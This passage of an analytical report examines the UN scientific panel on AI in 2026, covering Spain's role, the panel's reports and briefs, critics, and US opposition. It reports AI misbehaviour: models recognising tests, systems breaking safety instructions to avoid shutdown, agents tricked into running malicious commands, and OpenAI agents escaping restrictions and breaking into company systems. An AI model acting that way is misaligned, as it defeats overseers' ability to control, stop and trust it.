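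The next day, Sánchez took the campaign to New York, where he called for a global alliance for responsible AI. He was speaking at a forum on protecting children in the age of AI, promoted by President Macron of France during the opening of the UN General Assembly. He told the "tecno-oligarcas" (tech oligarchs) that "our children" came before their business, according to *Sánchez reclama una alianza global para una IA responsable* (Mosos Franco, 2026). The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also took part. Child safety was a sensible choice of subject, because governments that disagree about advanced AI can often agree on protecting children. But Spain took part as a guest, since France had promoted the forum.

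About two weeks later, parliament dissolved. Most of IA360's 12 months will fall under the next government, which can drop the plan.

### Criticism in Spain

The conservative news site Libertad Digital accused Sánchez of taking "refuge" in AI in its headline on IA360 (Barquin (2026), in *Sánchez se refugia ahora en la IA*). The charge is understandable, since he announced a year of new measures shortly before an election. But he had been making much the same argument at the UN since September 2025, so he didn't invent it for the campaign.

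Part of the technology industry wanted to regulate itself. Sánchez replied that he did not trust self-regulation and that it "doesn't work". López had given a longer answer in April, contrasting "sensible regulation" with "the law of the jungle" and listing harms such as scams against old people and false stories that discredit democracy. The government can also cite a survey that the digital ministry helped to commission, which found broad public support for more digital regulation. These are reasonable answers to a company that wants no rules, but they would not satisfy one that accepted the EU's rules and wanted to know how Spain would enforce them, because the bill setting out enforcement had lapsed.

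Some of the criticism concerned the government's own use of power. In June, ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that the AI bill worried the country's top data protection authority, who wanted society to be "vigilant". The bill covered police-style biometric identification as well as companies' products, so a privacy regulator had reason to read it closely. This concern is a useful corrective to Sánchez's speeches, which usually presented companies as the danger and the state as the protector.

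In mid-September the government announced a planned law for artists that would stop anyone from using generative AI in the arts without a contract and payment, according to Público's *El Gobierno impedirá mediante ley orgánica que la IA generativa pueda usarse* (2026). Parliament had less than three weeks left. Announcements like this one let critics argue that the government promised more AI laws than it passed.

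In *PP y Vox apenas abordan la IA en sus programas del 29N* (2026), a column in the left-leaning newspaper Público, Bollero complains that the two opposition parties barely dealt with AI and seemed unconcerned about its effect on workers. This is a hostile reading, and Europa Press' *¿Cómo abordan la IA los partidos en sus programa electorales* (2026) did find AI in both parties' programmes, as well as the Socialists'. If Bollero is broadly right, the parties hardly argued about Spain's role in AI governance, so the November vote was not a rejection of it.

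### What Spain gained from hosting the panel

The meeting gave Sánchez an audience of scientists and UN officials for his views, and the panel's secretariat thanked Spain in its report. The government then cited the meeting in the slides for its AI bill in May and twice in the *Atlas* in August.

Hosting the Madrid meeting was more a result of Spain's position at the UN than a cause of it. Spain had signed the agreement for the Valencia lab almost a year earlier and finished co-facilitating the resolution eight months earlier, and a Spanish member had been on the panel for ten weeks. Hosting brought Spain no formal role afterwards. Other countries chaired the Geneva Dialogue, and hosting one meeting gives a country no special rights over the panel's work.

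Several of the government's larger claims are still supported only by its own statements. It called the €3 million the most ambitious voluntary contribution any country had made to the UN on AI governance. That may be true, since few countries have given much, but the size of the panel's other donations is not public, and the UN said only that the lab has Spain's "support" when it announced the lab. The rankings show that Spaniards use AI a lot, not that other countries follow Spain's lead. In the election report carried by ABC News, the Associated Press listed women's rights, green energy, immigration and criticism of Israel as the causes Spain had led under Sánchez, but did not mention AI. Such a short summary is weak evidence, but it suggests that Spain's claim to lead on AI governance was not widely known outside specialist circles.

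The PP's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, is likely to become prime minister if the two parties agree on a coalition when the new parliament meets in December. His government would have to decide whether to reintroduce the AI bill and whether to keep paying for the Valencia lab once the €3 million runs out.

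## What the panel published after Madrid

Between July and November 2026 the panel published a preliminary report and two thematic briefs, one on AI agents and one on how countries can build their capacity to use AI. The preliminary report came out on 1 July, ten weeks after the Madrid meeting opened. It covers the subjects of all seven working groups.

### What the preliminary report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI opened its report by arguing that AI spreads faster than earlier technologies and that governments cannot keep up. ChatGPT, the members wrote, reached 100 million users in two months, while the World Wide Web needed about 15 years to reach a billion. This overstates the difference, because the second number is ten times the first and ChatGPT's users already had internet connections. These are some of the report's findings in its seven subject areas:

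| Subject | Progress or benefit | Risk or limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI science | The best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent | Some models can tell when researchers are testing them, so results may mislead |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes | Tools that pass clinical tests can still fail where local infrastructure is poor |
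| Economy | Roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940 | Gains on single tasks may not add up to growth across the economy |
| Security and environment | Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025 | Attackers tricked AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts |
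| Human rights, information and democracy | Human rights assessments offer an established way to find and reduce harm | In an experiment, one model shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points |
| Flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as human contact | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes |
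| Governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist | Few come with a measure of whether they work |

Many of the best-supported benefits come from systems built for one task. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. The Indian eye screening saved thousands of people from blindness, but it relied on an existing network of clinics to treat them. In food aid, evidence from 12 countries suggests that households eat more regularly when early warnings trigger help before a crisis.

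The members chose general-purpose AI as their main subject, but their strongest examples of benefits often fall outside it. They acknowledged that task-specific systems are easier to govern in fields such as medicine. A health ministry could reasonably conclude from the report that it should buy a good screening tool before a chatbot.

General-purpose systems feature more heavily in the passages on harm. About one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. At least 24 per cent of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and studies of mental health use found harmful responses in 9 per cent of interactions. The report also describes lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to the deaths of young users.

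On the loss of control over AI, Bengio said at the launch that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That statement is not very informative on its own, because science can offer no such guarantee for many technologies. The report offers more specific evidence from laboratory tests, in which AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.

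### How good the evidence is

The report draws on academic studies, news stories, statistics from international organisations and AI companies' own publications. Boxes present case studies on subjects such as food security, elections and cyberattacks. The quality of the evidence varies a good deal. The box on AI tutoring describes a randomised experiment in Turkish schools. Much of the box on cybersecurity relies on what Anthropic published about its model, Mythos. In the chapter on applications, the members wrote that a health assistant was 93 per cent accurate in sorting patients and a "comparable foreign solution" 85 per cent, without naming either product or the country.

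The International AI Safety Report appears in the bibliography under two numbers. The members cited it for several of their central claims, including the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on weak evidence and perhaps acting too late. They also cited it when saying that the public largely depends on developers' goodwill for assurance that AI is safe.

The panel's members assessed other people's research but did not replicate it, and outside experts had not yet reviewed their report. Amandeep Singh Gill, whose UN office coordinates the secretariat, therefore went too far when he said, according to the United Nations, that the realities in the report were "now on the record, independently verified".

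Such a review would probably have caught some inconsistencies. The executive summary says automated chemistry laboratories have increased "the speed of materials discovery" more than tenfold. The chapters claim only a tenfold increase in data throughput, and a laboratory can produce ten times as much data without finding useful materials ten times as fast. The chapter on human rights says 99 per cent of deepfake videos target girls and women. An earlier passage makes a similar claim only about deepfake pornography, which is almost certainly what the members meant.

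A more important problem is that the economics chapter defines one forecast in two ways. The text gives 1.2 per cent a year as the median estimate of AI's contribution to American productivity growth by 2030, but a footnote describes the same figure as total productivity growth. If the footnote is right, AI's contribution must be smaller, because some of that growth would happen without it. A finance ministry that used the number from the text could then overestimate its tax revenue.

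### How fast the tasks are growing

In news coverage, Le Poidevin reported that the complexity of the tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months. The executive summary gives this rate only for the length of "certain software tasks". A task can be long without being complex, such as copying out a telephone directory. The confusion is understandable because the caption of the panel's own chart also refers to complexity.

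The estimate comes from METR, the non-profit that tests AI agents. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues describe the method in *Measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* (2026), which the panel cites:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and the researchers record how long each one takes.
2. AI agents attempt the same tasks.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people needed.
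4. They read off the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is its "time horizon".

If people need time *t* for a task and the agent's horizon is *h*, the curve puts the agent's chance of success at 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*). The number *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever *b* is. If *b* is 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks but only a third of eight-hour tasks. An agent with a four-hour horizon therefore cannot be relied on to complete a four-hour task.

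The panel's chart shows a doubling time of 6.6 months for the earlier period and 4.6 months since October 2024, so the summary's range of four to seven months mostly reflects an acceleration. Over a year, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3, and doubling every four months multiplies it by 8. An agent with a four-hour horizon would reach a 40-hour working week in 15 months at the chart's faster rate and in 22 months at its slower one.

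Later data suggest that progress has not slowed. The panel's chart also shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests into one scale and had been rising by 15.3 points a year since April 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rise at about 14 points a year since September 2024. Two months later, in *The Epoch Brief*, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, up from the previous record of 169 and above the earlier trend. The index does not measure the length of tasks, so it cannot confirm the doubling time.

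The panel's other test scores soon became outdated. It reported a top score of 45 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. In November Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, though the model could use tools, which makes the test easier. The panel also reported that AI developers used AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. By September the share at Anthropic was over 90 per cent, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

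The panel forecast that agents would "soon" do software work that takes people days or weeks, and this was already coming true when the forecast was published. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how AI agents translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

AI agents' success still depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. That month they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A government therefore can't use a doubling time for software to predict when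 AI will affect its tax inspectors or nurses.

### What the panel left open

The members named seven areas in which they could not yet draw confident conclusions. These included jobs, productivity, the effectiveness of governance, and the environmental harm from AI and its supply chain, from mining to the disposal of old hardware. They knew that AI was lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology, but not how much this raised the risk of a deliberate pandemic. They also could not explain how millions of private conversations with chatbots together affect society, because most studies capture a single moment.

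The chapter on AI science sorts future developments into short, medium and long term but gives no dates. It puts "self-improving agents" in the long term. Readers can't tell whether that means five years or fifty, which matters to a government deciding what to prepare for first.

The report gives some subjects less attention than the plans and discussions of the spring had suggested. One working group had the environment in its title, but the group's chapter spends little more than a paragraph on it and doesn't estimate AI's use of electricity or water. Before the Madrid meeting, Menna El-Assady had wanted the panel to consider which decisions need human expertise. The report covers this in a few sentences, and reserves for people the tasks that are uncertain or require ethical judgement or knowledge of the context. It gives much more attention to El-Assady's call for more languages, with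 a case study, a map and repeated discussion.

At the June briefing, the United Arab Emirates had asked about people with disabilities and about humanitarian work. The members covered humanitarian work in their case study on food security. The executive summary briefly mentions accessibility and assistive technology, but no chapter covers disability. The members had to leave topics out because they had about 35 pages for the whole field, but they did not list disability among the gaps.

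### Salvaggio's objection to the definition of AI

The members defined AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". These systems work out from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, and their autonomy varies. Two weeks after publication, Salvaggio (2026) objected in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the definition leaves out the people who build these systems. If AI seems to learn and act by itself, governments may forget to ask who chose its goals and released it.

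He traced the change through earlier definitions, including two by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose wording many governments have borrowed:

| Definition | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Systems are "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Systems vary in autonomy |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | A system is "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
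| The panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Systems have "varying degrees of autonomy" |

The comparison supports Salvaggio on the wording. The OECD had already dropped any mention of the people who set the objectives in 2023, and the panel then dropped the objectives too. The panel also left out the hint of a designer that the EU had restored. Salvaggio also disliked the claim that AI learns from "experience represented by data", because it makes a text file sound like something a machine has lived through.

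Salvaggio connected the definition to Bengio's warnings about existential risk. He argued that these warnings help the industry by advertising how powerful its products are. This may be true of their effect on customers, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings are correct.

The best reply is that a definition of AI only has to settle which systems count as AI, and the law can assign responsibility afterwards. The EU AI Act, for example, defines "provider" and "deployer" separately and gives each of them legal duties. There was also a technical reason to drop "human-defined objectives". A system can learn a goal in training that nobody wrote down, and a definition limited to goals set by people might not cover that system.

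The rest of the report assigns responsibility more clearly than the definition does. The members wrote that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable" and that decisions about safeguards are made inside private firms. Salvaggio quoted their statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, but thought the definition undermined it. The definition does mention people. Right after the part of the definition Salvaggio quoted, the members explained that models learn from "human cultural traces" such as texts and images, although this treats people as a source of data rather than as the ones in charge.

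This answers the charge that the report erases human responsibility, but not the narrower complaint about the definition. Officials often copy a definition into a law or strategy without the surrounding chapters. The panel could have started with "machine systems that people design and train", which would have added five words without excluding any system it wanted to cover.

### The September brief on AI agents

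The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks had escaped their restrictions and broken into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing each step. The brief draws on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* summarises it.

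The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it:

- The system has a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended.
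- It is capable enough to pursue that goal.
- Its environment allows it to do so.

Bengio said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", and at least implied that this was the first time. The agents were being tested when the incident began, but the systems they broke into were real.

If all three conditions are necessary, removing any one should prevent the harm. A company could train the agent differently, use a less capable one or secure its environment better. But the conditions affect one another. A more capable agent may escape an environment that would have contained a weaker one, so better security may work only for a time. The panel therefore concluded that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people would keep control of more capable agents.

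The members did not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one. They also refused to treat their uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. Both positions are sound, because one incident can show that something is possible but not how often it will happen, and nobody has yet tested the systems that companies will build in 2028.

The press release was less careful in saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It also said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked". If OpenAI neglected basic precautions, the incident cannot show whether good ones would have failed. The evidence on the agents' goals is more worrying, because better security would not have changed what the agents were trying to do.

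Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the panel had blamed the model for a company's failure. In their view, the developers had made the system's behavior likely by giving the agents a fixed goal, taking away the legitimate ways to reach it and enforcing few rules. They saw no need for a disputed theory of catastrophic risk when ordinary liability already gave governments grounds to act.

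Tucker and colleagues also objected to the language. The panel's members had explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind. They added that this behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices", which partly answers Salvaggio's complaint. But elsewhere they wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward. Tucker and colleagues are right that this attributes a motive, and that the text an agent produces about its reasoning may not reveal what caused its actions. Still, doubts about an agent's inner life do not change whether it broke into a computer.

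Both explanations can be true, since a company can be careless about security and also train agents in a way that produces bad goals. Liability would give it a reason to fix both problems, but its engineers would still have to find out how. In the brief, the members pointed to difficulties with liability, such as proving what caused the harm and paying for losses too large for one firm. These difficulties are real, but courts have dealt with similar ones after industrial accidents, so they are a weak reason to rank liability second.

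The brief kept closer to the panel's mandate than the preliminary report had. The members reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle danger, including through incident reporting and independent checks, and presented these methods as options. They noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Aviation faced the same problem, and shared reporting lets one airline learn from another's near miss. Even so, panel member Qinghua Lu effectively made a recommendation in the press release, saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

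### The November brief on AI capacity

The second brief covers what countries need to benefit from AI. The UN Innovation Network (UNIN) listed it on 20 November 2026 in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Two days later, on the eve of an AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown, Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported the brief's main finding, that a country can benefit from AI without developing the most powerful models. It can use existing AI systems, adapt open models or build its own.

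The members particularly emphasized data. A good collection of texts in a local language can serve many projects and outlast any one model, yet it attracts the least investment. A country with such a collection can adapt an open language model on rented computers at modest cost. It can also work with native speakers to write its own tests, because a system that performs well in English may perform badly in other languages, where its safeguards may also be easier to get around.

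*UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) repeats some of the brief's figures, which it took from Morocco World News. About two billion people, or 24 per cent of the world's population, were still offline in 2026. Between April and June, 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, against 16.2 per cent in the Global South. Among OECD members, 83 per cent had a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39 per cent required a risk assessment before putting a system into use.

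Boechat wrote that the panel "urged" countries to build their own systems and "recommends" adapting existing technology. The UNIN summary contains no such advice and leaves each country to choose a path that suits its priorities. The difference is small in practice, because a ministry with little money will take a finding that a cheaper approach works as advice.

One of the brief's claims needs more support. According to Xinhua, the panel said that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by building narrower systems or adapting open models, with guardrails in place for the most powerful ones. This is plausible for a tool that recognises crop diseases, but less convincing for an open language model, because the panel had warned in July that users can remove such a model's safeguards and that its developer cannot withdraw it. A country that adapts an open model depends less on a foreign company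 but takes over some of the work of keeping the model safe.

### The annual report due in 2027

Neither brief covered a subject on the list the panel published in July. The members had said they would respond to pressing issues as they arose, and the OpenAI incident was clearly one. But by late November the panel had still not published a brief on the environment, which was the first subject on the list and the one the preliminary report covered most thinly.

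The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The members plan to consult more outside scientists and to take account of what governments said in Geneva. They do not appear to have published an outline or a cutoff date for evidence. The cutoff will matter a good deal for the chapter on AI agents. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 4.6 months, it will grow about four and a half times between July 2026 and May 2027. A chapter finished in January would miss the last four months of that growth, in which the horizon would nearly double.

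## Whether the panel can influence governments

The panel has no power over governments, so it can influence them only if its findings change their decisions. Citations are a poor measure of this. A minister can quote the report to support a policy the cabinet chose a year earlier, and an official who changes a draft law after reading the report may never mention it publicly. In the five months after the preliminary report came out, several governments and UN officials cited it, but no government appears to have credited it with a change of policy.

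### Expectations in early 2026

Ambassadors, UN officials, experts and company representatives met in New York to discuss the panel's prospects a week before the General Assembly appointed its members. They thought the panel could fail by claiming too little, leaving governments too uncertain to act, or by claiming too much and presenting a narrow view as certain. According to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), they recommended a small core writing team, peer review and an open account of why experts disagree.

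The members created something like that writing team in Madrid, but they published without outside review and explained few of their disagreements. If they erred in the report, it was probably by claiming too little, since they warned of catastrophe without estimating how likely it is.

The British representative told the Assembly on 12 February that governments would use the reports widely only if they trusted the panel's independence and rigour. According to the UN's record, he urged the members to agree on how to write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. Almost ten months later they do not appear to have done so. The panel's supporters still back it. The EU, which had asked hard questions about conflicts of interest, told the Geneva Dialogue that it attached "particular importance" to the panel's work. The missing procedures matter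 more with governments that already doubt the panel, because they give those governments an easy reason to dismiss findings they dislike.

Guterres was more optimistic. In New Delhi that month, he said the panel would help countries "move from philosophical debates to technical coordination", according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance*. The first Dialogue, in Geneva, only partly bore this out. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among experts two weeks later. Several were fairly positive about the talks, but others thought they had stayed abstract and could not see where they would lead.

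### Why the United States opposed the panel

At the February vote, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, opposed the panel. She said that AI was outside the UN's competence and that the organisation should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said that the United States would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and she objected to how the UN had chosen the members. "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate," she said, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

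Her point about authority doesn't fit the panel, which can't make rules or even recommend them. It makes more sense as a worry about future international rules, because the panel's findings may strengthen the case for them when states review the Global Digital Compact in 2027. The fear of authoritarian influence has some basis, since the panel includes experts from China, Russia and Iran, but the United States has as many members as China, and no government edits the text. The complaint about selection is stronger, because the UN named the three bodies that reviewed the candidates but does not appear to have explained why it chose these 40 out of more than 2,600.

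Later in February, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, attacked the wider project, telling the summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) names the UN's Global Dialogue as one of the forums that maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

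In the same speech, Kratsios offered those countries American AI systems, with help from US development lenders and Peace Corps technical volunteers. The United States therefore wants to sell AI to many of the governments that the panel is trying to inform. Those governments could use the panel's findings on dependence to negotiate better terms, which the United States might not welcome, but no American official appears to have given this as a reason for opposing the panel.

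The American position softened a little. On 1 June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The panel's report covers all three subjects. Helberg said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed.

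The transcript of the co-chairs' briefing on 19 June contains no American statement, but Tanner and colleagues report that the United States took part in the Geneva Dialogue in July at working level. It sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Most other governments also attended, although CSIS had written in 2025 that American opposition cast doubt on the Dialogue's future.

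At the General Assembly in September, President Trump rejected global efforts to control AI, according to Euronews' *¿Robots asesinos o superinteligencia?* (2026). Over the year, the United States continued to object to UN governance of AI but remained willing to attend a UN meeting and discuss particular harms.

### Can the panel matter without the United States?

Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, and its government can regulate them more directly than any other government can. If it ignores the panel, the findings may never reach the officials best able to act on them.

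Other governments still have some leverage. Kratsios said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three-quarters of them outside the United States. A company that wants those customers has to follow the laws of the countries where they live. If 20 governments required the same safeguard because of the panel's evidence on manipulative chatbots, an American company might find it cheaper to build that safeguard into every version of its product.

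Foreign rules on products for sale work less well against dangers that arise before a company sells anything. The agents described in the panel's September brief escaped while OpenAI was training and testing them, so such rules would not have prevented the escape. The government of the country where the company trains its models has much more control at that stage.

Governments also seem willing to work with both Washington and the UN. In June the United States held a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The ten new partners included Costa Rica, which had helped write the panel's terms, and El Salvador, which was about to co-chair the Geneva Dialogue. The EU also joined. Meanwhile, China was building a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July.

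These rival initiatives compete for ministers' time, but they also give the panel a possible role. A government that hears different accounts of AI from the US and Chinese governments has some use for a third account written by neither. However, the experts Tanner and colleagues describe agreed that any international forum would be more likely to succeed if the United States took part.

### Is one report a year too slow?

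When states were designing the panel, Morse and colleagues wanted each of its working groups to report twice a year, with extra reports on urgent subjects. This was reasonable, since several test results in the preliminary report were out of date within months.

The panel published a preliminary report and two thematic briefs in less than five months. The first brief appeared about two months after the OpenAI incident ended, which is quick for 40 people who have other jobs. But the panel has no fixed schedule for briefs, so governments cannot count on having one when they need it.

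A yearly report may also be fast enough for many decisions. Spain needed more than a year to finalise its AI bill, and building a data centre or training enough inspectors can take longer. For these decisions, a careful account of long-term trends is more useful than the latest test score. But a regulator facing a new kind of cyberattack needs information within days, which neither an annual report nor a brief can provide.

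Publishing more often would not remove the delay in the research itself. The panel acknowledged this delay in its press release, Xinhua reported. If economists need two years to measure an effect on jobs, a panel that reported monthly would repeat for two years that the answer is unknown.

### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

Participants at the February meeting in New York had also warned the UN against duplicating existing work. The panel's chapters on risk overlap with the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. Tanner and colleagues found that both cover disruption to jobs, biological threats, cyberattacks, deepfake harassment and effects on personal autonomy. Both also describe weaknesses in how companies measure and reduce risks before releasing a system.

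At the Geneva Dialogue, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society, wanted the panel to connect its work with other safety reports. These included a forthcoming one from the Global South, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. That would be sensible, because the panel could cite the Safety Report on the technical risks of advanced models, as it already does, and spend more of its time on subjects that report leaves out.

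Governments seem to want those other subjects. Before the Geneva meeting, the Dialogue's organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions about its priorities. Governments were the only group to put building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The panel devoted its November brief to capacity, and its July report covered farming, productivity and neglected languages, so the panel offers governments much that the Safety Report doesn't.

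The panel also offers more to countries with few experts of their own. Only about 2 per cent of AI research comes from Africa, according to the United Nations Foundation. The Maldives, which sent a minister to Geneva, has around half a million people and can hardly employ specialists in everything from cybersecurity to child psychology. Its officials could use the panel's report to question a company's sales pitch. According to IPS (2026), the panel warned that countries like this will fall further behind without scientific evidence.

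Findings from the panel and the International AI Safety Report are both free to read, but the panel has the advantage that every UN member can question its co-chairs and ask them to cover a subject. The panel has not made full use of this advantage, because officials in Bolivia or Iraq who know neither English nor French can't read its first report in full.

### Is advice without recommendations easy to ignore?

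The panel can report findings but can't tell governments what to do. A government that receives a recommendation has to accept it, reject it or explain its silence, but ministers can welcome a report on the concentration of AI without changing anything. Oweke's warning in June that governments ignore science with no connection to their priorities therefore applies especially to this panel.

The panel could give governments the same facts to negotiate from, even when they want different things. Suppose two countries disagree about whether companies should report AI incidents. If they also disagree about how many incidents occur, they may spend the whole meeting arguing about the numbers. If both accept the panel's assessment, they can discuss who should report what, and to whom.

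At a session of the Geneva Dialogue, co-chair Paula Bogantes Zamora, speaking for Costa Rica, opened with figures on how few notable AI models come from outside the United States and China. These figures also appear in the panel's report. She drew her own conclusion from them and from the figures on computing power: "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence". She meant that countries with the most computers also influence which risks researchers measure and in which languages they test AI.

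Costa Rica then proposed that governments agree on some basics before the 2027 Dialogue, including shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in more languages. This followed the panel's mandate, which is to supply evidence and leave recommendations to governments. Costa Rica was already inclined to listen to the panel, though, because it had co-led the negotiations that created it.

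The same figures could support other policies. Agreeing on the figures can shorten an argument about facts, but governments may still disagree about what to do. Kratsios might take the American lead as a reason for other countries to buy American systems quickly, while Sánchez would see it as a reason to depend on those systems less.

### What the IPCC changed

Many people have compared the panel with the IPCC. The news agency AFP wrote in February that the panel aims to do for AI what the IPCC does for global warming, in a report carried by New India Abroad's *US totally rejects global AI governance*. The comparison is encouraging on one point, because the IPCC doesn't recommend policies either and has still had considerable influence. It took a long time:

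| IPCC assessment | What followed | Years after the IPCC's creation in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| First report, 1990 | States adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 | 4 |
| Second report, 1995 | States adopted the Kyoto Protocol, with binding targets for rich countries, in 1997 | 9 |
| Fifth report, 2013–14 | States adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 | 27 |
| Special report on 1.5 °C of warming, 2018 | The United Kingdom made net-zero emissions by 2050 a legal target in 2019 | 31 |

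The order of events does not prove that the reports caused the agreements. Heatwaves, campaigners, cheaper solar panels and individual politicians also played a part. The reports' influence is easiest to trace in Britain. After the IPCC's 2018 report, the government asked its own climate advisers whether to change its target. They used the IPCC's science to recommend net zero, and parliament approved it within nine months of the report's publication. A country without a body that can turn such science into policy recommendations may find the AI panel's reports much harder to use.

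The IPCC has also influenced governments less visibly, through the methods it provides for calculating greenhouse gas emissions. Countries use these methods, so Brazil's figures can be compared with Poland's. AI has no equivalent, and the experts at the July discussion worried that governments were defining and reporting AI incidents in different ways, which would make the incidents hard to compare. The AI panel's task is to assess existing research, not to write such methods, but governments that want to write them could start from its definitions.

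The IPCC influenced climate treaties, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were still over 60 per cent higher in 2023 than in 1990. The United States helped create the IPCC but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and in January 2026 it announced that it would leave the IPCC. American support for the AI panel would be useful, but the climate record gives little reason to think it would determine American AI policy.

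### Where AI differs from the climate

Public weather stations and satellites collect much of the world's climate data, and scientists anywhere can check the IPCC's conclusions against that data. But AI companies own most of the data on how their systems behave in use, and they decide what to reveal about models they haven't released. The experts complained in July that outsiders could see little of how the leading companies manage risks beyond what the companies publish. Some suggested that companies should disclose certain information to the public and the rest only to official institutions and evaluators.

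The panel has no right to either. It was able to write its September brief because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed the incident and METR had investigated it. If a company kept a similar incident secret, the panel would have nothing to assess. It might get more information by promising confidentiality, but then readers could not check its conclusions.

AI also changes faster than the climate science that the IPCC assesses. Carbon dioxide traps heat the same way it did in 1990, so each IPCC report could refine the last one. A finding about an AI model may lose much of its value when the company replaces the model a few months later. The panel can reduce this problem by concentrating on things that change more slowly, such as companies' incentives or governments' ability to inspect those companies.

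The AI panel's job is in one respect easier than that of the UN's climate panel. Cutting emissions requires changes in power stations, farms, cars and homes in every country. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a few governments acting together could do a great deal, provided they included the United States and China.

### The outcome of the Geneva Dialogue

The first Dialogue drew more than 3,000 people, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 30 panel members were due to attend. CUTS International's *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 01* (2026) called the presentation of their report a central highlight of the opening day.

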